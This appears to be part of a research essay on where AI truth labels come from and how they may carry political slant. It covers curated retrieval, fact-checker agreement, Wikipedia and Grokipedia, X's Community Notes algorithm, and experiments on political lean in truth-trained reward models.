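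Search tools can do better than chatbots. Google's products avoided promoting the network, according to Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*. But in a test of foreign propaganda that NPR ran with NewsGuard, chatbots failed less often than search results did, and AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at mostly similar rates (NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026)).

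### Relying on a curator

A developer can keep out fake newspapers by letting the model read only approved documents. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with open web search. They asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 political claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Some models could search the web, and in one condition every model also received six summaries of PolitiFact articles, chosen for their similarity to the claim.

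The summaries improved macro F1 by 233% on average. This score counts both missed and wrongly assigned labels, weights the six labels equally, and is 1 when perfect. The summaries raised GPT-4o's score from 0.27 to as high as 0.90. Web search alone raised it by 0.50, which is most of that gain. For GPT-4o mini, search added 0.35 and the summaries 0.66. Two Gemini models did worse with search and hardly ever cited a page.

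However, each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, which was also the correct answer in the test. The right summary was among the six supplied for 98% of the claims, so a model had to do little more than recognise it and copy the verdict. Some of the benefit of web search may have come the same way, since GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers.

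The experiment is good evidence that models can use the right document when they have it, but poor evidence that they become more truthful, because a model that copied PolitiFact's mistakes would be marked correct. When PolitiFact withdrew its "Pants on Fire" rating for the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, a chatbot relying on these summaries would have dropped the rating too, without assessing the evidence about the virus.

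A model that relies on a curator in this way is at best as accurate as the curator. It also depends on which claims the curator chose to check. If fact-checkers examine one party's claims about crime more often than the other's, the model will have good evidence on the first party's claims and will have to rely on memory or the open web for the rest. Researchers could separate the value of PolitiFact's evidence from that of its verdicts by removing the verdicts from the summaries and comparing the models' ratings with those of a different fact-checker.

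Open search still involves choosing which sources to trust. The search-enabled GPT models that DeVerna and colleagues studied mostly cited fact-checkers and news outlets. Nearly 99% of the cited sources met NewsGuard's standard for general credibility, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The sources still leaned left overall, even when the researchers left out PolitiFact, the most cited one. The researchers measured the lean by which party's supporters shared each site on Twitter, so it reflects the sites' audiences and may not match their content.

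Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, compared the two approaches in Iceland, shortly before a referendum on reopening European Union membership talks. They tested a government-funded service that answers questions about the EU. A Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service and once from the open web. Five experts then reviewed many of the answers and their sources; the study did not use the curator's verdicts as the answer key.

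The experts objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers they reviewed, usually because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They objected to the curated articles far less often, and only for being out of date. The articles were from 2011 to 2013, so they often didn't cover current events, in which case the model declined to answer. One of the researchers works for the organisation that runs the service, but the study reports these gaps openly.

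Asking a model to prefer approved sources constrains it much less than restricting it to them. When Einarsson and colleagues put a list of trusted domains in the model's instructions, the share of its citations that went to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%. None of the 287 web answers cited Iceland's public broadcaster, the country's most widely used news source.

In June 2026 NewsGuard launched a stricter version, a $6-a-month chatbot that answers only from about 12,000 sources NewsGuard rates as reliable, including opinion sites from across the political spectrum (NewsGuard (2026)). This should keep out sites like the *Kalamazoo Beacon* if NewsGuard's analysts have identified them. But a conservative outlet just below NewsGuard's threshold is also left out of every answer, whereas in an ordinary search it might still appear further down the page.

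Einarsson and colleagues are wary of such restrictions, especially when a public body imposes them, because the curator then controls which information people can reach. At least a curated collection has a list of contents that critics can inspect. A developer could also ask two curators who distrust each other to assemble separate collections, then ask the same model the same questions with each collection. Any consistent difference between the answers would come from the curators' choices.

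## Labels made by agreement: fact-checkers, encyclopedias and crowds

Two curators who distrust each other may still approve many of the same documents, and their agreement is better evidence than either one's approval alone. Many truth labels also come from agreement among a fact-checking site's editors, an encyclopedia's volunteer writers or a social network's users.

As with experts, such agreement is good evidence only if somebody would probably have objected to a false claim. Otherwise it mostly reflects whom the researcher asked. A Republican's agreement that unemployment fell under a Democratic president therefore counts for more than a Democrat's. People from both parties may also agree that the unemployed deserve help, but that is a shared value rather than a fact, however many people agree.

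### How PolitiFact's verdicts became a dataset

At PolitiFact, a reporter proposes a rating for a politician's statement and a panel of editors votes on it. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, turned 12,836 of these verdicts into LIAR, a dataset for training programs to detect false statements. The statements date mostly from 2007 to 2016 and come from sources such as debates, TV advertisements, interviews and Facebook posts. Each is labeled with one of PolitiFact's six ratings.

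Some of the labels originally rated consistency rather than truth. PolitiFact also rates whether politicians have changed their positions, and Wang merged "full flop" into "false", "half flip" into "half-true" and "no flip" into "true". The dataset could therefore label a senator's statement false because she used to oppose a tax and now supports it, even if everything she now says about the tax is correct.

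Wang checked a sample of PolitiFact's reports and usually agreed with them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82 out of 1. The reports therefore convinced a careful reader, but a stricter test would have a second fact-checker investigate the same statements without seeing PolitiFact's reasoning.

One statement in LIAR is Nancy Pelosi's claim that under the new health care law "everybody will have lower rates, better quality care and better access". PolitiFact rated it false because even the study her staff cited suggested that some people would pay more. That is a fair reading of "everybody". But the sentence contains three predictions, and a model given only the label can't learn which of them failed.

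### Whether fact-checkers agree with one another

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected to such verdicts, arguing that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events happen. In their view, both practices assume that facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for real political debate about them.

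Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and so had repeated the selective sampling they complained about. She also inferred from how often fact-checkers agree with one another that they are accurate. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain this agreement just as easily as shared access to the truth.

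Uscinski's logic is right, for the same reason that agreement among experts with a common outlook is weak evidence. But frequent disagreement would damage Amazeen's case, so it matters how often fact-checkers disagree.

In 2017 Chloe Lim, a political scientist, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which gave false statements up to four "Pinocchios". Only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. On those, their kappa was 0.52, which Lim considered much too low for social science, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Fact checking*, the two gave the same rating to 49 of the 77 shared statements (64%) and a close one to another 22, so they agreed at least roughly on 92%.

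PolitiFact's editor told Poynter (2017) that Lim had matched the two scales too rigidly, because one Pinocchio could correspond to either Mostly True or Half True. Amazeen had found much higher consistency in earlier research on campaign advertisements, but she counted all degrees of inaccuracy as the same.

Most of the disagreement is about borderline claims. Lim found that the two fact-checkers usually agreed about obvious truths and falsehoods, but less often about statements in the middle of the scale, according to *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023). The paper also describes Marietta and colleagues' comparison of three fact-checkers, which agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the national debt. Only PolitiFact had checked claims about the influence of racism.

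Lee and colleagues made their own, much larger comparison, using a program to match articles from PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site. They found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked between 2016 and 2022. The ratings were identical for 521 of them. The researchers read the other 228 cases and found only one real contradiction. In 98 cases the two sites used different rating scales, in 59 they focused on different parts of the claim, and in 57 the claims weren't quite the same.

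This is good evidence that the two sites rarely reach opposite conclusions about the facts. It is less reassuring for a developer, because a dataset usually keeps the rating without the explanation. For example, both sites agreed that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because members' office budgets had gone up. Even after the researchers merged neighbouring ratings, such as False and Mostly False, about a quarter of the matched claims had different labels.

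Fact-checkers may also agree less when they can't choose what to check. In an experiment by Allen and colleagues, three fact-checkers rated the same 207 articles, and all three agreed on only 49.3% of them, according to The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site critical of fact-checkers.

Most labeled claims have been rated by only one fact-checker. PolitiFact had checked only about 6% of the claims that Snopes had, and second ratings are becoming rarer. Duke Reporters' Lab (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024, and the *Washington Post* has dropped its Fact Checker column.

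The choice of claims affects the labels too. Snopes rated 29% of the claims it checked True or Mostly True, compared with 11% at PolitiFact. A model trained on PolitiFact's verdicts might learn to rate political claims in general as less likely to be true, although the gap between the two sites comes from which claims their editors chose to check.

### Wikipedia's rules and their effect on its slant

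Wikipedia's editors also settle disputes by agreement, but under its rules they are meant to agree about sources rather than about the truth. The neutral-point-of-view rule requires an article to represent, fairly and in proportion, all the significant views that reliable sources have published. Under the related rule of due weight, a view's share of the article depends on its prominence in those sources, not on its popularity among the public or Wikipedia's editors.

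Wikipedia editors keep a list of the sources they argue about most often, with a rating for each. The *New York Times*, for instance, is rated "generally reliable". In 2017 editors "deprecated" the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, which means articles should almost never cite it. They have come to treat Fox News as generally unreliable on politics, though not on most other subjects.

These ratings may be justified, but they determine what counts as neutral. If the accepted sources mostly cover a policy's benefits and the rejected ones mostly cover its drawbacks, an editor who follows the rules will write an article mostly about benefits. When readers of the rejected sources call the article biased, the editor can truthfully reply that it complies with the neutrality policy.

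In 2012, Greenstein and Zhu measured the political slant of about 28,000 Wikipedia articles on American politics by counting phrases that one party in Congress used more often than the other. The early articles leaned Democratic on average. That average lean shrank over Wikipedia's first decade, mostly because new articles had the opposite slant rather than because editors corrected the old ones. Training on the whole encyclopedia might therefore give a model a fairly balanced mixture, but a chatbot that retrieves one article could still get a slanted one.

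In a 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, David Rozado had a language model rate the sentiment of Wikipedia passages that mention public figures. Passages about right-leaning American politicians and journalists were more negative on average than passages about left-leaning ones. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes the tendency as mild to moderate. Rozado found no such difference for British members of Parliament or American think tanks.

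The negative passages could be accurate, as could the social psychology abstracts that described conservatives more negatively. Rozado's result is therefore a reason to look for slant, but not proof of it. A better test would compare how Wikipedia describes similar conduct by politicians from each side.

Wikipedia's defenders can also point to several studies, cited in *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025), that found it roughly as accurate as other reference works. But many of those studies also found large omissions, and at the end of 2024 only 20% of Wikipedia's biographies were about women. This fits the weak form of P3, in which every sentence is true but the selection is lopsided.

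### Grokipedia as a change of trusted source

Critics who think Wikipedia's rules build in a slant can try to change the list of sources or replace the encyclopedia. Musk's xAI chose to replace it with Grokipedia, which launched in October 2025 and had over a million articles within weeks, all written by Grok. No community of editors has to agree on the articles, so they depend on one model and xAI's instructions to it. Some chatbots have cited Grokipedia, so its contents can reach people who never visit it.

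In July 2026, Vlahos and colleagues published an audit of articles about 1,394 members of government from around the world. All had held office between 2016 and 2023 and had a suitable article in both encyclopedias. Political scientists had already scored the politicians' parties on nine issues, including economics, immigration and LGBT equality. Four language models rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

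Overall, the models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 30% of the Wikipedia articles as biased, usually in the politician's favour. They differed greatly in strictness, but all four, including Grok, rated more of Wikipedia's articles than of Grokipedia's as neutral.

| Model acting as judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 35% | 15% |
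| Grok | 70% | 66% |
| Mistral | 87% | 79% |
| DeepSeek | 90% | 84% |

The two encyclopedias favoured different politicians. When a politician's party was one standard deviation further right on economics, the Grokipedia rating rose by 0.22 points, but the Wikipedia rating didn't change significantly. When the party was one standard deviation more supportive of LGBT equality, the Wikipedia rating rose by 0.08 points and the Grokipedia rating fell by 0.10. These are averages on a five-point scale, so the typical effect on a single article is small.

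The audit's weakness is its judges. Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's own rule, which might have favoured Wikipedia. They repeated the ratings without the definition on 100 pairs of articles, and 86% of the ratings didn't change. But this check doesn't rule out that the judges themselves favour Wikipedia. All four models were probably trained on a great deal of it, and may have learned to treat its tone as neutral. Vlahos and colleagues argue that Grok's criticism of its own encyclopedia shows that the bias is really in the articles. This conclusion is too strong, because Grok barely distinguished between the two encyclopedias and could share any bias the other models have.

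The audit didn't compare the models' ratings with people's. Until somebody does, ideally with readers from both the left and the right, it is moderate evidence that replacing Wikipedia's sources and editors changed the direction of the slant without removing it.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

X's Community Notes deals with biased raters by requiring agreement between users who usually disagree. Its early version, Birdwatch, instead required at least 84% of raters to find a note helpful. A large group with the same politics could meet that threshold by itself.

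Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. A model predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant reflects how generous raters are overall, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The viewpoints are positions on a line, and their product raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The model estimates these positions from which people rate the same notes alike, without labels for who is on the left or right. The note term is the appeal that remains after all this is accounted for, and the original rule showed a note to the public if its note term was at least 0.40.

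Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning users rate two notes. Note A gets helpful ratings from 95% of the left-leaning users but only 5% of the right-leaning ones. Note B gets them from 70% of each group. If helpful ratings are simply counted, note A wins by 77 to 70.

Now give left-leaning raters a viewpoint of +1 and right-leaning raters −1, set the constant to 0.25, and ignore differences in generosity. For note A, the note term n and the note's viewpoint v must satisfy

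0.25 + n + v = 0.95 and 0.25 + n − v = 0.05

For note A, adding the equations gives n = 0.25, so v = 0.45. For note B, both equations equal 0.70, so n = 0.45 and v = 0. Note B passes the threshold of 0.40 and note A doesn't. The left's four-to-one majority makes no difference, because the model attributes the left's enthusiasm to viewpoint.

| | Votes for "helpful" | Note's viewpoint | Note term | Shown? |
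|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 77 of 100 | 0.45 | 0.25 | No |
| Note B | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |

If no right-leaning users had rated note A, the ratings alone couldn't show whether it was good or merely popular with the left. The algorithm is designed to favor the second explanation. During fitting, it adds a penalty of 0.15 times the square of the note term but only 0.03 times the square of the viewpoint. The two must add up to 0.70 to explain the left's ratings, and the total penalty is smallest when the note term is about 0.12 and the viewpoint is about 0.58, so note A would still stay hidden.

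A simpler kind of bridging agreement scores each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least, so note A would score 5% and note B 70%. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, combined this rule with the Community Notes formula in discussions among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The final statements had at least 84% support from every side, but they included joint demands to world leaders, which are value judgements. Bridging agreement can therefore reflect shared values as readily as shared facts, and a developer who wants truth labels has to separate the two some other way.

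### Whether bridging selects better notes

Wojcik and colleagues tested notes in surveys of Twitter users. People who saw a note that the algorithm had rated highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone, and the effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey, both groups found the algorithm's choices more helpful than the supermajority rule's, Republicans by about 10 percentage points and Democrats by about 3. These are good results for a system meant to persuade both sides, but they are only indirect evidence of accuracy, because a false note could persuade people too.

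Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared notes from before and after February 2022, when a new algorithm replaced the majority rule. They asked ten independent people to judge 160 of the notes. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The algorithm also reached a verdict on a smaller share of notes than the majority rule did.

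The crowd also depends partly on the professionals. Stewart and colleagues cite a report by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, which found that 8.3% of all proposed notes reached the public, compared with 12% of those that cited a professional fact-check. When a note and a fact-checker agree, the note's writer may simply have read the fact-check.

### True notes that nobody sees

Wojcik and colleagues deliberately set a high threshold for showing notes, because they thought it worse to show a bad note than to miss a good one. This is a judgement about inductive risk, and the good notes it misses are mainly on divisive subjects. Stewart and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never gained enough agreement to appear.

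*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X had shown 27% of the notes about scams but only 7% of those about immigration. Some of the immigration notes were surely bad, but accurate ones also face political opposition, while hardly anybody has a political reason to defend a fake cryptocurrency giveaway.

Their main finding, from September 2026, is that people disagree about notes in at least two ways, whereas X's model allows for only one. They fitted the same kind of model with two viewpoint lines to 213 million ratings of 2.3 million notes. To check that the extra line was real, they used part of the data to predict ratings the model hadn't seen. The typical error was 0.377 with no viewpoint lines, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three, so the second line improved the predictions and a third made little further difference.

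The first line roughly matches left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine are furthest out on it. This is plausible but uncertain, since they could assign a topic to only 21% of the notes using keywords. They have better evidence that the second line reflects people's outlook and not just the subject of a note. Raters' positions, learned entirely from notes on other topics, helped predict how they would rate notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine.

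The researchers then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. Of these, X had shown 71.5% of the notes that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. For example, a note might correct a claim about vaccines by citing a health agency. Readers on the left and right who trust the agency might like the note, while readers who distrust the agency reject it. X's model would give the note little political slant and not much appeal, and would not record who liked it.

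Adding the second line wouldn't be enough to get these notes shown, because their note terms are low in both versions of the model. X would also have to change its rule for showing notes. Requiring agreement across both divides would hide even more notes, while accepting agreement across either would show more. The finding matters for truth labels because people who argue about trusted sources are disputing trust in institutions, and a label based on left-right agreement doesn't settle that dispute.

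### A few very active raters

The algorithm balances viewpoints, but it can only use the ratings that people choose to give. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, February 2026) found that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of the ratings. The busiest tenth of raters were also more politically one-sided than the rest, judging by how they rated notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans.

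Nudo and colleagues then reran X's published code without the busiest raters. Removing ten of about 1.3 million raters hid 4,587 of the 152,565 notes that the public could otherwise see, or 3%. Removing 10,000, still under 1% of raters, caused much larger changes.

Ten people having that much influence doesn't show that they abused it. Very active raters supply much of the evidence the model uses to place everyone else, so removing their ratings would change the status of some notes near the threshold whatever their politics. Removing the same number of ratings at random, for comparison, would show how much of the effect comes from these particular raters.

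Some people try to manipulate the outcome. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. About three hours after somebody proposed the note, it had enough agreement to appear. The account that had spread the story then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note unhelpful. Within about a day, the note no longer had enough agreement to appear. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

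To limit the influence of unreliable raters, the original algorithm ignored anyone whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than two-thirds of the time. But that filter can't distinguish a troll from a careful person who is often right when most others are wrong.

### The errors each kind of label would make

A developer who used these three kinds of agreement as truth labels would import different errors.

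| Source of the label | What people agreed on | Main errors as a truth label |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker's verdict | A rating for a claim that journalists chose to check | Inconsistent grades for borderline claims, one label for several claims, and any outlook the journalists share |
| Wikipedia article | A summary of sources that editors accept | The slant and omissions of those sources |
| Note shown on X | That the note is helpful, according to people who usually disagree | Few labels on divisive subjects, and opinions that both sides share |

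The fact-checkers' errors are the easiest to reduce. A developer can split compound claims, discard the middle grades and keep the evidence along with the verdict. This would remove most of the measured disagreement, but not a bias that all the fact-checkers share.

To detect a slant in Wikipedia's list of accepted sources, the developer could compare articles with the best sources that the editors rejected and look for well-supported facts missing from the articles. Checking individual sentences won't reveal this kind of slant.

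The most serious mistake a developer could make with Community Notes would be to treat a post without a visible note as true. Suppose 100 false posts about an election each have an accurate note, and 74 of the notes stay hidden, as in the report on election misinformation. The developer would label 74 false posts "true", an error rate *a* of 74% in the label-error formula. The rate would probably be much lower for scams, so the model would learn to be stricter about fake giveaways than about election rumours. If one party's supporters spread more of those rumours, the missing labels would favour that party, even though every visible note had support from both sides.

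Leaving such posts unlabeled is safer. A developer could go further and use only claims on which a fact-checker, Wikipedia and a visible note all agree. Those labels would contain few errors but would mostly cover the claims that were easiest to settle. On immigration or the national debt, the model would have to rely on what it had learned elsewhere.

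## Experiments on whether truthfulness training shifts political lean

In 2024, Fulay and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the first direct test of whether models trained only on undisputed facts, about subjects like chemistry, geography and film casts, lean left or right. Their models leaned slightly left, though such facts give a model no obvious reason to lean either way. The result is the best-known evidence for P4, the premise that training transmits a leaning even to topics that the labels never covered. But the lean could have come from the labels, pretraining, the style of the test statements or facts contained in them, and the experiment can't separate these possible causes.

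### Truth labels without politics

The team first tested three public reward models that other groups had trained on people's preferences between answers. All three gave left-leaning political statements higher scores than right-leaning ones. Fulay told Communications of the ACM that the team had wondered whether the human preference labels introduced the bias, since people's preferences can reflect their opinions.

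To exclude opinions, the researchers trained their own reward models on truth labels alone. They used TruthfulQA, FEVER, SciQ and about 4,000 simple statements, such as "orangutans are great apes", that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for the study. They paired each true statement with a false one. In one FEVER pair, the true statement is that Usain Bolt sprints, and the false one is that he cannot compete in sports.

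They also searched the datasets for political keywords, read the matches and removed the political ones, which made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. In SciQ, for example, they found 35 questions about climate change.

The researchers used base models from Pythia, a family of open models whose pretraining text is public, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They paired each size with each of four datasets and trained each of the 12 combinations five times, on different splits of the data.

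They then had every model score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One pair was the left-leaning "Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents" and the right-leaning "Paid family leave should be voluntary and determined by employers". In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap was usually wider in larger models.

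Twelve coin tosses would produce at least 11 heads only about 0.3% of the time. But the 12 results aren't independent, because all the models learned from the same pretraining text and scored the same statements. A quirk in either could have pushed all 12 in the same direction.

### The size of the lean

Fulay and colleagues estimated the lean with a regression that predicts a statement's score from the model, the topic, the political side, and the combination of topic and side. The main effect of being right-leaning was −0.050 points in the truth-trained models and −0.516 in the ordinary reward models. By the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, a gap of 0.050 means the model gives the left-leaning statement a 51% chance of being the better one, and a gap of 0.516 means it gives a 63% chance.

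The ordinary models may not lean ten times as far, because reward scores have no common scale. A model trained for longer or on easier pairs tends to spread its scores more widely. If one model's scores are ten times as spread out as another's, the same lean will look ten times as large. A fair comparison would divide each gap by the spread of that model's scores. The researchers did this in their charts of the ordinary models, but their regression uses raw scores.

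The lean also varied by topic. Each figure below is the main effect plus the regression's adjustment for that topic. A negative figure means that the left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Truth-trained models | Ordinary reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.232 | −0.669 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 | −0.538 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 | −0.860 |
| Immigration | −0.101 | −0.349 |
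| Climate change | −0.066 | −1.371 |
| Minimum wage | −0.014 | −0.599 |
| Healthcare | +0.017 | −0.544 |
| Taxation | +0.031 | +0.125 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 | −0.483 |

The truth-trained models leaned right on five of the 15 topics listed in the paper, including education, higher education and the death penalty, but only the death penalty figure is above 0.031. The ordinary models leaned right only on taxation. The truth-trained models leaned left most strongly on labour unions, and the ordinary models on climate change. The truth-trained models' support for the death penalty would be odd if truth labels had simply taught them a liberal outlook.

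### The missing control runs

The researchers shuffled the order of the training examples in each run, but they report no runs with shuffled or reversed labels. They also don't report how the models scored the political statements before training.

A model trained on shuffled labels reads the same text and gets the same number of updates, but it learns nothing about truth from the labels. If such models leaned left as often as models trained on correct labels, learning to prefer true statements couldn't be the cause. A model trained on reversed labels would learn to prefer falsehoods. If a preference for truth produces the left lean, this model should lean right by about the same amount. If models leaned left with both correct and reversed labels, the lean would have come from something other than the labels.

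Scores from before training matter because a reward model can favour one side by chance before it is trained on any labels. Developers usually make a reward model by adding a scoring layer to a language model, and this layer starts with random numbers. Fulay and colleagues trained each model for only one pass through its dataset, which may not have been enough to erase an accidental lean. Scoring many untrained models with different random numbers would show how large a gap chance alone can produce.

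Training can probably change a model's political scores whatever the text is about. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) further trained four small chat models on political and non-political datasets. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 agree-or-disagree items. The models' scores changed significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons after training on non-political text, and in 24 of 32 after training on political text. These counts don't show whether the scores moved left, and the test is unreliable for language models because rewording the instructions also changes the results. Still, a researcher who had used only one kind of text, with no control run, could easily have attributed the change to its content.

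The regression's small standard error, 0.014, doesn't solve this problem. It is small mainly because there are many political statements, and adding more can't show what would happen with a different base model or random seed. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication. Pythia dates from 2023, and even the largest version used here is far smaller than today's leading models, so a replication on newer models would be valuable even without extra controls.

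### Whether the labels could have leaned

The labels are the least likely source of the lean. If they were responsible, a textbook publisher's politics would have to affect statements about gluons and the ozone layer, or Wikipedia's politics would have to affect statements about who acted in a film. The four datasets also rely on very different authorities: textbooks, Wikipedia, a few researchers' judgement and two chatbots. If the politics of these authorities caused the lean, it should have differed more across datasets. The lean was similar with all four, which suggests a shared cause, such as the base models or the political statements.

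The labels weren't perfect, however. The researchers inspected several hundred of the training statements written by chatbots and found that only 90% to 95% were objectively true or false, although MIT News described the training statements as "known to be objectively truthful". The search for political content may also have missed some. Its list of topics includes taxes, policing and the environment, but not religion or evolution, and biology textbooks discuss evolution at length. The researchers could easily remove questions on those two missing topics and retrain the models.

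If the labels were neutral, the lean didn't come from trusted sources, though truthfulness training might still have caused it by bringing out something the base model had already learned.

### What the base model had already learned

The Pile, Pythia's pretraining set, contains much more left-leaning than right-leaning text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues took large samples from the training sets of three open model families and had language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. In the Pile, 4.46% of documents leaned left and 1.75% leaned right, a ratio of 2.55. The true ratios could be higher, because in a test on news articles the classifier correctly identified 59% of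 left-leaning articles but 75% of right-leaning ones.

The researchers also compared the training text's positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' positions. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. For Pythia it was 0.66, with so much uncertainty that the true figure could be zero, partly because Pythia gave many unusable answers. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that the text caused the models' positions.

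Ceron and colleagues found that the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, unlike the other models they tested, slightly favoured restrictive migration policies. But the truth-trained Pythia models in the MIT study gave higher scores to left-leaning statements about immigration. This makes simple copying a less plausible explanation of the MIT result and suggests that truthfulness training did more than expose opinions Pythia already held. It is weak evidence, because the two studies used different versions of Pythia and different tests.

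A more promising idea is that the base model had learned to associate truth with the left. This depends less on how much of the training text leans left than on whether accurate text leans left more often than inaccurate text. Suppose that 70% of the accurate political writing in the training text leans left, but only 50% of the inaccurate writing does. A model trained to reward accuracy might then also reward left-leaning language, because the two often went together in pretraining. Ceron and colleagues didn't measure the documents' accuracy, but they recommend studying how political positions relate to factuality.

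*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that reward models keep what they learned in pretraining. The researchers had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one was built from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

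Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama tended to prefer words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma words about relationships. The base models showed the same difference before any preference training. The researchers then trained reward models from both families on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Two models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 preferences still showed a large gap, though that team's method may preserve more of the base model.

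SciQ and TruthfulQA are far smaller than these preference datasets, so training on either would probably leave most of Pythia's earlier associations in place. But Christian and colleagues studied preferences for words like "love" and "freedom", not for left- or right-wing views, and they used preference labels instead of truth labels. They show that a base model's values can survive in a reward model, but not that this happened at MIT, where all the base models came from one family.

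Larger models usually leaned further left, which fits this explanation because larger models learn more associations from the same text. Christian and colleagues found that the difference between Llama and Gemma also generally grew with model size. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of seven chat models in 14 languages, found that larger ones gave more libertarian-left answers. But larger models also learn more facts, so they might lean further left because they are better at identifying which political statements contain true claims.

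Studies disagree on whether base models lean left. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that their policy recommendations mostly lean left, though less than those of chat models. An earlier study by Santurkar and colleagues found that base models started further right and moved left with additional training. Base models often give inconsistent answers to direct questions, so researchers have also looked for political associations in their internal activity.

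### Truth and party inside the model

A common tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the numbers inside a model as it reads. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to train a probe on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Given one Republican tweet and one Democratic tweet, the probe correctly identified which was which about 94% of the time. When asked directly for the party behind a single tweet, the model was right only 64% of the time. The two figures measure different tasks, but they suggest that the model has much more information about party than its answers show.

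Tam's second study, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), compared this chat model with its base version on 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would". The base model often continued in a partisan voice, while the chat model gave balanced summaries. On the probe's scale from Democratic to Republican, the chat model's scores covered less than a quarter of the base model's range. Tam concludes that alignment training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, left the partisan structure intact and mainly disconnected it from the output.

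This is good evidence that a model can write neutrally while still representing party politics internally. It is weaker evidence about where that representation came from. Tam trained the probe only on the chat model and acknowledges that the base model's scores may therefore not measure partisanship. A second probe trained on the base model would help settle this.

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) came closer to the MIT experiment by training probes to detect truth. They had a language model write 4,596 pairs of true and false statements based on Wikipedia articles about uncontroversial subjects. One pair differed only in whether *2001: A Space Odyssey* was a science fiction film or a romantic comedy. They trained three kinds of probe on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, and all three classified at least 94% of new statements of this kind correctly.

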